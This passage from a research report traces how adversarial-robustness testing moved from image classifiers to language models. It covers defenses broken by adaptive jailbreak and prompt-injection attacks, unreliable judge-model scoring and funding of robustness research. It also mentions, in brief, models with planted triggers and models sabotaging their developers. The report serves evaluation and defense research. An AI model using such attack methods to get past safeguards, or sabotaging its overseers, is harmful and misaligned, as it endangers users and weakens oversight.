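Image researchers changed their habits. According to Carlini, only three of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 came from papers with no adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues could also get the source code for all thirteen, publicly or on request, so they did not have to rebuild the defenses, as had been necessary in 2018. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) called testing with AutoAttack "an unwritten rule". *Auto-ART* still used RobustBench's scores in March 2026.

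The habits did not guarantee good tests, since all thirteen defenses still failed. Developers learned that they had to include an adaptive attack before they learned to design a strong one. AutoAttack helped because it required less skill to use. It could not replace an expert, but it set a minimum standard that novices could meet and reviewers could check.

### What language model researchers took over

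Shared benchmarks are the most visible practice that language model researchers inherited from adversarial-examples research. HarmBench provides roughly 500 harmful requests and JailbreakBench roughly 100, so researchers can test jailbreaks on the same requests. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, credits such benchmarks with defining threat models and consistent scoring. AgentDojo tests prompt injection against AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks.

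Some of the researchers who helped create RobustBench also went on to work on language models. Edoardo Debenedetti is the first author of the AgentDojo paper. Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion showed in 2024 that simple adaptive attacks could bypass the safety training of leading language models. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites their result and traces the standard for testing language model defenses back to Tramèr and colleagues, calling adaptive evaluation "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims".

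The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a taxonomy that describes attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The 2019 guide uses the same three parts to define a threat model. The UK's AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a public framework for testing language models. Shared terms and software make adaptive tests easier to describe and run, but neither requires developers to run them.

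Software for testing language models is also less standardized than software for testing image models. *AdversariaLLM* cites RobustBench and CleverHans, an early library of image attacks, as examples of how shared standards helped computer vision. It describes language model testing as fragmented and full of bugs, with many researchers writing their own code instead of using an existing framework. Correcting errors in how the software prepared text for the model raised one attack's measured success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the attack, model and test requests unchanged. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect faulty code instead of a good defense.

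Later researchers have only partly adopted the rule about clean accuracy. For a chatbot, the equivalent is how often it answers harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak. *AdversariaLLM* measures this with sets of safe requests that look harmful. According to its comparison, the well-known frameworks HarmBench, StrongREJECT and garak do not measure it.

### The lapse in adaptive testing

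The strongest evidence that language model researchers neglected the central rule is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. They defeated twelve recent language model defenses, most with success rates above 90%, although developers had reported rates near zero for the majority of the defenses.

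Nasr and colleagues identify two common faults in the original tests. Many developers reuse a fixed set of prompts that once worked against an earlier model. Others run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defense, often with little computing power. Companies do this as well as academics. Nasr and colleagues' examples of testing with fixed prompts include Meta's Llama team and xAI.

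Benchmarks can encourage the first fault when they fix the attacks as well as the harmful requests. Researchers need a fixed list of requests, like a fixed set of test images, to compare results. But developers can train or adjust a defense until it blocks a fixed set of attacks, and its score is then little evidence that it would block a new one.

Nasr and colleagues judge that adaptive testing of language model defenses is "strictly worse" than adaptive testing in adversarial machine learning was a decade earlier. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Tramèr and colleagues' finding that almost no developers of image defenses used adaptive attacks in 2017. The claim is more persuasive if it is about how much developers can learn from a careless test. Even without adaptation, PGD is a fairly strong attack on many image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues describe the automatic attacks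 on language models as slow, expensive and less reliable, so a developer who doesn't adapt them learns less when they fail.

The study's researchers chose defenses to cover a range of techniques and tested each roughly as its developers had, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defenses or to estimate how all published defenses would do. Carlini and Florian Tramèr also took part in the image studies, so this is another result from a small group of expert attackers.

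Work from other groups shows a similar but less dramatic pattern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive tests of defenses against prompt injection. On one small model, the success rate of the best attack, averaged over the defenses, rose from 21.7% in fixed tests to 41.8% in adaptive ones. On another, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defenses that looked best in the fixed tests let through up to half the adaptive attacks. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases for each model, selected because the models were vulnerable to them, so the figures are rough.

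Practice seems to be improving. Every result in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) comes from an attacker who knows the defense, and the paper identifies the one defense that the researchers lacked the resources to attack adaptively. Progent's developers ran adaptive tests on their own system, which restricts what an AI agent may do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an independent repetition of that test, though the results are preliminary and have not been peer reviewed. It also notes that the surveys of agent defenses it cites list mechanisms and gaps but do not run a standard, independent adaptive test.

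### What a norm needs besides a paper

Language model researchers had the 2019 guide from the start, and many knew the history behind it. They differed from image researchers mainly in the tools they had for following the rule. Image researchers had a tool that let them apply part of it with one command and get one number. Language model researchers have no equivalent, partly because they haven't agreed on a limit, like a perturbation budget, on what an attacker may write. *AdversariaLLM* records the number of queries, the time and the computation that each attack uses, which at least lets researchers compare attacks that use equal resources. A grant to maintain such tools could improve testing more than another set of guidelines would.

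Reviewers then have to insist on the test, since developers otherwise have little incentive to try hard to break their own defenses. AutoAttack made this easier because even reviewers who could not design an attack could ask for a defense's score. For language models, reviewers could require developers to describe an attack built for the defense, report how much computing it used, and run it on a version of the model with the protection removed. The last requirement comes from the 2019 checklist and needs no new research.

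Independent re-testing is the hardest part to sustain. Carlini and colleagues counted one paper that re-examined earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones, and argued that re-testing would remain worthwhile even if every developer followed their advice. RobustML had already had too few volunteers. Re-testing costs more for language models, because researchers have found it too expensive to run every adaptive attack on every test case, and people still find weaknesses that automatic attacks miss. Nasr and colleagues urge companies to keep using human testers and to tell those testers how the defenses work. AI agents may eventually take over some of the routine work, but somebody will still have to pay for the computing, check the results and publish them even when they are unremarkable.

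## Who paid for the research, and what did philanthropic money add?

Companies and governments took part in research on adversarial examples from the beginning, while philanthropic funders started late and gave little. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made at least 18 grants for robustness research, totaling $7.1 million. Most began in 2021 or later, after other funders had paid for adversarial training, randomized smoothing and AutoAttack. The grants may have helped most by supporting people early in their careers, though companies might have hired many of them anyway.

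### Was it an independent academic field?

Technology companies employed only some of the researchers. Szegedy and colleagues came from Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy all worked at Google when they published the one-step attack. University researchers then led for several years. Carlini and Wagner were at the University of California, Berkeley, when they broke defensive distillation. Mądry's group was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Croce and Hein built AutoAttack at the University of Tübingen in Germany.

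Companies stayed involved throughout. When Zico Kolter helped prove the smoothing theorem in 2019, he worked for both Carnegie Mellon University and a research center run by Bosch, the German engineering company. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set the 2020 record on CIFAR-10. The team of four that broke thirteen defenses that year included Carlini, by then at Google, and researchers from Stanford, Tübingen and MIT.

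The US government contributed too. In 2019 its defense research agency, DARPA, announced a program called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the program's teams, and researchers from both set the 2023 record. Bartoldson and colleagues, who set a new record in 2024, work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government lab.

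A researcher's employer is only a rough guide to who paid for the research. Matthias Hein holds a chair endowed by Bosch and has won a grant from the European Research Council, a public body, according to a profile by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder that now supports him. He also received money from Open Philanthropy. The German Research Foundation, also a public body, is spending €565,000 on a three-year project on the mathematics of adversarial robustness, the University of Würzburg reports. Philanthropic money often went to groups that already had other support, so its effect is hard to isolate.

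### What Open Philanthropy paid for

The table lists grants made specifically for robustness and is probably incomplete, so the total is a minimum. The figures come from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures, its main donor, except those for Shibani Santurkar's grant (Longterm Wiki, *Grant*, 2026) and the Oxford grant (University of Oxford, *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety*). A dash marks an unconfirmed date.

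| Recipient | Date | Sum | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry, MIT | – | $1,430,000 | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt, Washington | – | $730,000 | Adversarial robustness, early career | Good Ventures |
| Wieland Brendel, Tübingen | – | $590,000 | Robustness, early career | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthias Bethge, Tübingen | Early 2023 | $575,000 | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
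| Lin Li and Yarin Gal, Oxford | 2026 | $371,000 | Adversarial training of language models | University of Oxford |
| Aditi Raghunathan, Carnegie Mellon | After August 2021 | $343,235 | Adversarial examples | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford | August 2021 | $330,792 | Adversarial robustness, early career | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar, Stanford | August 2021 | $330,792 | Adversarial robustness, early career | Longterm Wiki |
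| Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | – | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner, Berkeley | – | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
| Dawn Song, Berkeley | – | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia, Southern California | August 2021 | $320,000 | Robustness to attacks and to unfamiliar data, early career | Good Ventures |
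| Matthias Hein, Tübingen | – | $300,000 | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie, Santa Cruz | January 2021 | $265,000 | Adversarial robustness, early career | Open Philanthropy |
| Chaowei Xiao, Arizona State | August 2022 | $200,000 | Adversarial robustness | Good Ventures |
| Xiangyu Zhang, Purdue | – | $170,000 | Robustness of language models | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie, Santa Cruz | January 2023 | $114,000 | Two graduate students | Good Ventures |
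| Aditi Raghunathan, Berkeley | August 2021 | $87,829 | Postdoctoral research | Open Philanthropy |

Nine of the grant descriptions list Catherine Olsson as an investigator, meaning an employee who examines proposals. Three of these grants have known dates, all in 2021, so the other six, including the grants to Mądry, Kolter and Wagner, probably date from about then.

Seven of the 18 grants supported early-career or postdoctoral researchers, and those seven totaled $2.7 million. Only two of the 18, worth $541,000 together, mention language models in their stated purpose, although other recipients were free to study them. The three Tübingen researchers together received slightly more than Mądry did.

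Other grants covered robustness among several topics. The earliest went to Percy Liang at Stanford in May 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* gives the amount as $1,337,600 over four years and lists robustness to attack first among four topics he might pursue. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records that Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley received $1,111,000 in December 2019 for students working on robustness, value learning and other subjects. Liang received another $1.5 million in November 2021 for AI safety in general. Counting all three grants in full would bring the total to about $11 million.

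Some money also went to related security problems. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning received a $150,000 grant for work that included a taxonomy of known attacks, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning — Machine Learning Security Research*.

Liang's first grant paid $320,000 to $350,000 a year for about three graduate students and a fifth of his research time, or a little over $100,000 a year for each student. At that rate, a typical three-year robustness grant of $330,000 would support one student. The robustness grants were small by the funder's present standards. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and training in August 2026, which averages more per day than the total of all 18 robustness grants.

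### Which results came before the money?

By January 2021, the earliest confirmed grant date in the table, researchers had already published PGD training, the main studies of broken defenses, the 2019 testing rules, randomized smoothing, AutoAttack and RobustBench. About 70% of the rise in the CIFAR-10 record between 2017 and 2024 also came before these grants.

Open Philanthropy chose researchers with proven records, who had done much of this work before they received its grants. Schmidt and Tsipras were Mądry's coauthors on the 2017 adversarial training paper, and Wagner had already published his work on distillation, Kolter on smoothing and Hein on AutoAttack.

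Liang's 2017 grant is the main exception, because it came when certified defenses were new. He, Raghunathan and Steinhardt published one of the earliest in January 2018, but the grant had started only the previous July, so they may well have begun the work without it.

Grantees also published useful results later. In 2022 Kolter co-wrote the paper on smoothing with off-the-shelf models, and Brendel co-wrote *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. Both papers probably came out during three-year grants that began around 2021. Hein helped break the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defense in 2024, perhaps after his grant had ended. Other groups built the record-setting classifiers of 2023 and 2024.

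Even exact dates would not show what the money caused. A funder that picks productive researchers will see good papers during its grants even if the researchers would have written them anyway. Most professors have several sources of money, and a grant for work they already planned may free other funds for something else. No grant record shows what those funds then paid for or whether it was any good.

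A grant's date can mislead readers about which papers it funded. Arizona State University received $200,000 for Xiao's research in August 2022, but $180,707 remained when he moved to the University of Wisconsin–Madison about a year and a half later, according to Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*. Most of the grant therefore couldn't have supported the papers he published in between.

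A grant's stated purpose can also mislead. Open Philanthropy describes Bethge's $575,000 as support for adversarial robustness. The University of Tübingen's *General support for Professor Bethge's research in the field of Computational Neuroscience* lists what is probably the same award, from Good Ventures, as general support for his research and laboratory. Flexible money can be valuable, but some of it may have paid for research on other subjects.

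A stronger test would compare grantees with similar researchers whom the funder considered and turned down. Nobody appears to have published one.

### Where did the people go?

Open Philanthropy's first stated goal for Liang's 2017 grant, ahead of technical progress, was to build "a pipeline for younger researchers". There are signs of such a pipeline. Raghunathan and Jia had been Liang's doctoral students before they received their own robustness grants, and Santurkar and Tsipras had been Mądry's students before they received theirs. Raghunathan's two grants supported her first as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley and then as a professor at Carnegie Mellon, where she can train students herself.

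Some of the field's best-known researchers have taken positions at language model companies. Mądry joined OpenAI in 2023. Carlini, who does not appear among the grantees, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025. Kolter kept his university post but joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In 2023, he and Carlini had co-written a paper on automated jailbreaks that worked against several companies' chatbots. These prominent cases don't show what share of the grantees or their students made a similar move.

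Others took up related problems at universities. In June 2025 Song received $3.39 million to build a benchmark of how well language models can carry out cyberattacks, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*. That is about ten times her robustness grant, but the benchmark measures what an attacker could do with a model rather than how well the model resists attack. One of Hein's doctoral students studies the robustness of models that handle both images and text, and tests OpenAI's models as a freelancer.

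Florian Tramèr, who led the 2020 study of thirteen defenses, became a professor at ETH Zurich. According to Longterm Wiki's *ETH Zurich Foundation (USA) — Machine Learning Research Support*, he and a doctoral student, Javier Rando, received $25,000 in November 2023 to run a competition on detecting Trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A very small grant for a competition can get many people to practice attacking and testing models.

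Companies would probably have hired the leading researchers even without the grants, so not all these careers can be counted as a return on that money. Mądry was already well known for his 2017 paper, and Google had employed Goodfellow and Carlini long before most of the grants. Once companies began selling chatbots that people tried to break, they had their own reasons to look for experts in attacks.

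The case for the grants is stronger for students and postdoctoral researchers, because someone has to pay for their training before a company can hire them. But a student without the grant might have found other funding, or written a thesis on another part of machine learning and learned about attacks later. My best guess is that the grants more often changed what some young researchers studied than whether they became researchers, but the public record isn't enough to confirm or rule this out.

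### What does the funder say now?

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published an assessment of its robustness grants. Open Philanthropy said in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that its early grants were old enough to show "material signs of our impact", but it was referring to all its work, including global health and farm animal welfare. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen explain that the funder was unsure which interventions would help when it started on AI in 2015, so it paid for academic research and training and gave researchers considerable freedom, even when they disagreed with one another. Berger and Oehlsen list adversarial robustness among the safeguards they still value, but do not judge what the earlier grants achieved.

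Renewals are a weak substitute for an assessment. In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it would decide whether to continue supporting Liang after its technical advisers had reviewed his work, his plans and his record of bringing students into the field. It then renewed his funding at a larger yearly sum. But it had been optimistic about renewal from the start, and thought the most likely obstacle was that Liang or his students might lose interest in the subject. Xie and Raghunathan also received further grants.

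In 2025 the funder returned to robustness with much more money. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) set aside roughly $40 million for technical AI safety, to be spent over five months in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Of its 21 research areas, five came under adversarial machine learning, and Open Philanthropy marked four of those as favorites:

- inputs that make language models pursue forbidden goals
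- tests of whether safeguards would stop a model trying to sabotage its developers
- models with deliberately planted triggers
- alternatives to adversarial training

The last of these reflects doubts about adversarial training, the method that worked best for images. Open Philanthropy says in the accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), that adversarial training of language models "generalizes poorly and degrades general capabilities". It suggests latent adversarial training as one alternative. A language model turns a message into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it produces a reply. In latent adversarial training, the developer searches for changes to the activations that cause harmful behavior, rather than for messages that do, and trains the model to behave well despite those changes.

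This method shares a difficulty with image research: the developer has to decide which changes to allow. Current versions search within a distance ε of activations that the model has produced. A rare and dangerous message might produce activations much further away, while some changes within the limit may not correspond to any message. Open Philanthropy asked for better limits, and the Oxford grant pays for research on this problem. Li and Gal, working with Stephen Casper of MIT, plan to search more widely but only among activations that a real input could produce. The project runs from March 2026 to July 2027.

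The guide also shows how far the funder's interests differ from those of a company under attack. As alternatives to adversarial training, the funder wanted methods that make a single model safer, and it excluded filters and monitors placed around the model. On jailbreaks, it cared more about inputs that cause misbehavior by accident than about deliberate attacks. It also preferred research on rules that developers train into a model to research on rules given in a prompt, which are the usual subject of prompt injection work. A project to build practical protection against prompt injection would have been a poor fit for this part of the call.

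Open Philanthropy adopted the main lesson from the broken image defenses. Proposals for testing safeguards had to include a strong team of attackers. Methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge had to withstand attackers with full access to the model's parameters. A funder can make such tests a condition of eligibility.

The small number of earlier grants may reflect a shortage of staff as much as doubts about the subject. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at the organization, wrote in an online comment that its limited capacity to assess grants had held back its spending over the previous year or two. He added that his team had looked for missed opportunities and found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

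More recent calls emphasize new organizations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* seeks founders for ambitious AI safety projects, and *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists information security among the gaps they could fill. The funder's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Its 2026 announcement about expanding its AI work does not mention adversarial robustness. The funder may still support robustness research, since an announcement about its biggest bets would be unlikely to list a $371,000 project at Oxford.

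Researchers can also apply to Schmidt Sciences. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, for projects lasting one to three years. A new philanthropic funder would therefore need to ask whether a good robustness proposal had already gone to Coefficient Giving or Schmidt Sciences and, if so, why they had turned it down.

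## Is robustness a harder problem in language models?

Robustness is harder to measure in language models than in image classifiers, and probably harder to build into the model itself. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, first released in February 2025. Two of the four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had helped break many of the image defenses. The four argue that researchers failed to solve a toy problem and then moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their argument about measurement has strong support, but their argument about solving the problem is less secure, because a company that runs a chatbot can use protections that the standard image task excludes.

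### Four differences from image classifiers

Success is harder to measure for attacks on chatbots than for attacks on image classifiers. If a classifier labels a cat as guacamole, a program can detect the error by comparing that label with the correct one. An attack on a chatbot succeeds when the reply is harmful, and nobody has a formula for harm. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini asks what mathematical function would equal 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even people struggle with this, since someone without expertise can't tell whether the instructions would work. And a harmful reply doesn't always mean the attack achieved anything, because the model may only be repeating a dangerous passage that the user just typed.

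The attacker's limits also differ. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each color value by at most eight steps, because a larger change could turn the cat into something else and make "cat" the wrong answer. Bomb instructions are harmful whatever the user typed to get them, so researchers have no similar reason to limit the message. The attacker may write one sentence or hold a long conversation, tell a story or submit gibberish. Some researchers let the attacker retrain the model, which is realistic when a company has published the model's parameters. Allowing this on the image task would be pointless, since anyone could retrain a classifier to get every answer wrong.

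Attacks on language models are also harder to search for. In an image, a pixel's red value can move from 120 to 121, and the gradient shows whether that would raise the loss. Words have no small steps between them. Attackers also lack a loss that measures harm, so their programs optimize a rough stand-in. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting searches as extremely inefficient and close to random. People still tend to find better attacks on language models than programs do, although programs do better against image classifiers.

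In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that the automated text attacks of the time mostly failed against a chatbot with safety training. But in models that accept pictures as well as text, small changes to a picture easily produced toxic replies.

The last difference is that commercial models change without notice. The classifier that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 stayed the same, so other researchers could test it again with AutoAttack three years later. Outsiders can't retest a chatbot that the company has since updated or replaced. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how researchers score attacks, covers only models with public parameters, partly for this reason and partly because sending harmful requests to commercial services often led to account suspensions.

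Even an unchanged model may not have a single robustness score. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested seven models against three attacks, with each model in a default state and several others. In 18 of the 21 combinations, the attack succeeded more often in at least one of the other states than in the default. Some of this could be chance, because the highest of several noisy results will often exceed the default. But many of the increases were large, so a score from the default state can be misleading.

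### A failed attack proves very little

The difficulty of searching text can make a weak defense look strong. Let v be the share of harmful requests for which some working attack exists, and let d be the share of those attacks that the tester manages to find. The measured success rate is

s = v × d

Suppose a tester measures an attack success rate of 6%. The true share of vulnerable requests could be 6%, if the tester found every attack that exists, or 100%, if the tester found attacks for only 6% of the vulnerable requests.

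A defense can therefore lower s by removing weaknesses, which reduces v, or by making them harder to find, which reduces d. Gradient masking makes weaknesses in image classifiers harder to find, but researchers have ways to detect it and get around it. With language models, d can be low even before anyone adds a defense.

Experiments by Carlini and colleagues show how badly low attack success rates can mislead. They tried to make chat models produce particular toxic words. In the harder of two setups, the better of their two attacks succeeded 6% of the time against Vicuna, a model trained to avoid such output, and 2% of the time against LLaMA, a chat model with no such training. By these figures, the lack of safety training would seem to have made LLaMA no less safe than Vicuna, and even somewhat safer. The researchers then tested the attacks on cases where they had already found a working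 input by brute force, and the attacks still failed to find it.

"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" (2023) predicted that better text attacks would succeed. Later that year, Carlini, Kolter and others published automated jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. The low success rate of earlier attacks on Vicuna had reflected the tools available in early 2023.

A defense can also lengthen an attacker's search without stopping it from succeeding. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, tried to stop three small language models from ever writing the word "purple". They chose this goal because a program can check it perfectly. After training, all three models avoided the word on every ordinary test question. Under an automated attack, they avoided it at most 3.5% of the time.

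The researchers then trained the models on examples of the attack. After this training, the models resisted new examples of the same kind every time. But when the researchers ran the search again on the trained models, the models avoided the word less than 9% of the time. One of the three seemed to resist the new search at first, until the researchers changed how they ran the attack.

On one model, a successful search for attack text took about 100 steps before any training, more than 500 after ordinary training and 2,300 after training on attacks. A tester who gave up after 1,000 steps could have reported a nearly perfect defense. Training on attacks has some value, since the attacker needs about 23 times as many steps and each step uses more computing than before. But the attacker has to run the search only once, because the text it finds works on many questions.

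In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says that he knows how to test an image defense but doubts that anyone can yet do the same for a language model. Experts can often show that a language model defense fails, as the October 2025 study did for twelve of them, but they still have no routine way to show that one works.

### When a language model keeps the score

Measuring robustness requires finding attacks and then deciding whether each one worked. A large test can produce hundreds of thousands of replies, too many for people to read. Early researchers used software that looked for standard refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a successful attack. Most researchers now use another language model, called a judge, to decide whether each reply is harmful.

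*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example of phrase matching misclassifying a reply. A model was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, but it instead warned parents to keep detergent away from children. The software counted the reply as a successful attack because it contained no standard refusal phrase.

Judges make subtler mistakes. Davis and colleagues scored the same attack with three judges, giving each the same instructions, and measured success rates from 6% to 88%. Two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same attack works on the same model.

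*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares judges' labels with people's. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and ran five kinds of attack on four models. One judge screened the replies, and people then labeled 6,642 of those it flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and counted 3 or above as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 replies themselves and hired people to label the rest. They checked 90 of the hired workers' labels and agreed with 95%.

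People considered only 1,437 (22%) of the flagged replies harmful, so the first judge was wrong about the other 78%. (The paper swaps the two percentages, printing 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless.)

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful and half harmless. The judges did little better than chance; the paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Changing the score at which a reply counts as harmful did not solve the problem. Neither did combining several judges, because they often made the same mistakes.

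Such errors inflate the measured success rates of attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, an attack that tries 10,000 variations of a request will almost certainly produce at least one false alarm, which the tester will record as a success. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, tried up to 10,000 variations of each request. On one model it had the highest reported success rate of any attack compared, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's errors.

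They corrected the reported success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. If an attack reports 80% success and people confirm a quarter of the flagged replies, the corrected rate is 20%. This method can overcorrect when a request produces many flagged replies. If each of ten has an independent one-in-four chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 94%. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

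The study's title overstates what it found. People labeled only flagged replies, so the study left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to doubtful cases, not to all replies. Still, the doubtful cases largely determine an attack's reported success rate. The study also can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed, because nobody labeled the replies it passed as safe. The four judges date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. However, the three judges that Davis and colleagues compared were newer, though small, and still disagreed by 82 points.

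Davis and colleagues propose a judging method that reduces disagreement between judges. A language model reads only the reply and infers what request it would answer. It then compares this reconstructed request with similar but different ones to see which best matches the original. This reduced the range of judges' scores for the same attack from 82 points to 12, which makes results easier to compare. But the method misses some successful attacks, especially when the reply is harmful but incomplete, so its scores will tend to make models look safer than they are.

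A judge can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer may protect a model with a filter that resembles the judge. If the two are identical, the filter blocks every reply the judge would flag, so the measured attack success rate is zero, even though harmful replies that both mistake for safe still reach the user.

Researchers are still working on a standard procedure for measuring resistance to jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) acknowledges that choices unrelated to the attacks could affect the results of earlier versions, and tries to specify the whole process so that others can repeat it.

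### Could text be easier to defend?

Several arguments point the other way, and the most technical is that an attacker has fewer things to change in text than in an image. Carlini concedes in his talk that an image may have a million adjustable numbers, while a message may have only a thousand words. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial images to the combined effect of a huge number of tiny changes. An attacker who has only a thousand words to change, and can't change any of them by a tiny amount, cannot use this effect in the same way.

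A language model can receive far too many different messages for anyone to check them all. If a message has 1,000 words or word fragments and the model knows 100,000 of them, there are 10^5000 possible messages. An ImageNet picture has vastly more permitted versions, up to about 10^143,600 under the usual limit on pixel changes, but nobody can search either set completely. An attacker can also replace every word in a message with any other, while an image attacker must stay close to the original picture. A chatbot that accepts pictures also has the weaknesses of an image classifier.

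Carlini replies that text may be easier to defend, but that nobody would know whether a defense had worked. This is a good reason to distrust claims of success, but a chatbot could still be quite robust even if nobody could demonstrate it.

Another argument is that preventing jailbreaks requires less of a model than classifying images robustly. An image classifier must never call a cat guacamole but must still recognize guacamole, whereas a chatbot can refuse to give anyone instructions for making explosives, whatever their reason for asking. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Some researchers have tried to detect harmful behavior from a model's internal activity and stop it. Rando and colleagues compare this with detectors of adversarial images, which later attacks defeated.

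Their reply is strong only when the forbidden output is vague. In the purple experiments, training and every method of screening or rewriting the user's message failed, but a filter that checked the model's output worked, because a program that deletes every reply containing "purple" can't miss one. So a developer who can say exactly what the model must not produce, such as a particular password in its original spelling, already has a reliable defense. Keeping the model from mentioning the color at all is still hard, because the filter would let "violet" through.

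Kim and colleagues recommend separating the definition of a harmful output from its enforcement. They found that simple output filters nearly solved several existing safety benchmarks, because the filters could apply each benchmark's own definition of harm. But those definitions were poor, so a high score showed only that the developer had enforced them well.

The argument from forbidden outputs also barely applies to prompt injection. Sending an email is correct when the user requests it and wrong when the request comes from a hidden instruction, so a developer can't simply forbid it. However, success is easier to define for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, which makes this part of Rando and colleagues' case weaker for prompt injection. They list it among the areas where success is hard to define, but they also write that a tester can often measure success directly, for example by checking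 whether the model sent the email.

The most practical argument that language models are easier to defend is that a company does not have to rely on the model alone. It can also filter messages and replies, watch for suspicious behavior and ban accounts. The standard image task excluded such measures by giving the attacker full knowledge and unlimited attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed, but one who is banned after ten has about a 10% chance.

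Rando and colleagues accept that these measures have helped protect users, but they object that complicated and secret systems prevent outsiders from testing them properly, and that similar secrecy has led to serious security failures. The account suspensions that kept commercial models out of the judging study show that companies do act against people who send harmful requests, and that this also obstructs honest researchers.

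This objection is again about what outsiders can know, and a company could answer much of it by giving independent testers full access. A better reason to doubt these measures is that attackers can open new accounts or practice on a similar model whose parameters are public. The measures also can't protect a model whose parameters the company has published, because anyone can run it without the filters.

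Rando and colleagues also accept that newer models may resist the average attack better, but they argue that security against the worst case has "barely improved". Their own argument undermines this claim, because if researchers can't measure robustness reliably, they can't be sure that it has stayed the same. In the abstract, they say only that the field "may be failing to produce meaningful progress", which the evidence supports much better than the title.

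### Should researchers return to a simpler task?

If vague goals are the problem, researchers could choose more exact ones. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that image researchers spent years improving scores without testing their defenses rigorously, and that language model researchers are repeating the mistake. They propose breaking the subject into smaller problems with results that others can measure, reproduce and compare. One example relies on detecting slurs, and in another a model must keep a key secret, so a tester only has to check whether the key appears in the reply.

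Rando and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They accept that demonstrating attacks on real products is useful even when nobody can define harm precisely. But for scientific understanding, they recommend studying formal problems like the one image researchers studied, and argue that there is little hope for the broader problem if researchers can't make progress on these.

One objection is that research on small changes to images already had a simple, measurable task and tests that anyone could repeat, yet a decade of it produced defenses that often failed against other kinds of change. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this objection, along with the gap between simple tasks and real threats. Gilmer and colleagues warned in 2018 that studying an abstract version of a security problem, without also working to secure real systems, makes it harder to think carefully about the threat. They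 wanted new abstractions that captured realistic attackers.
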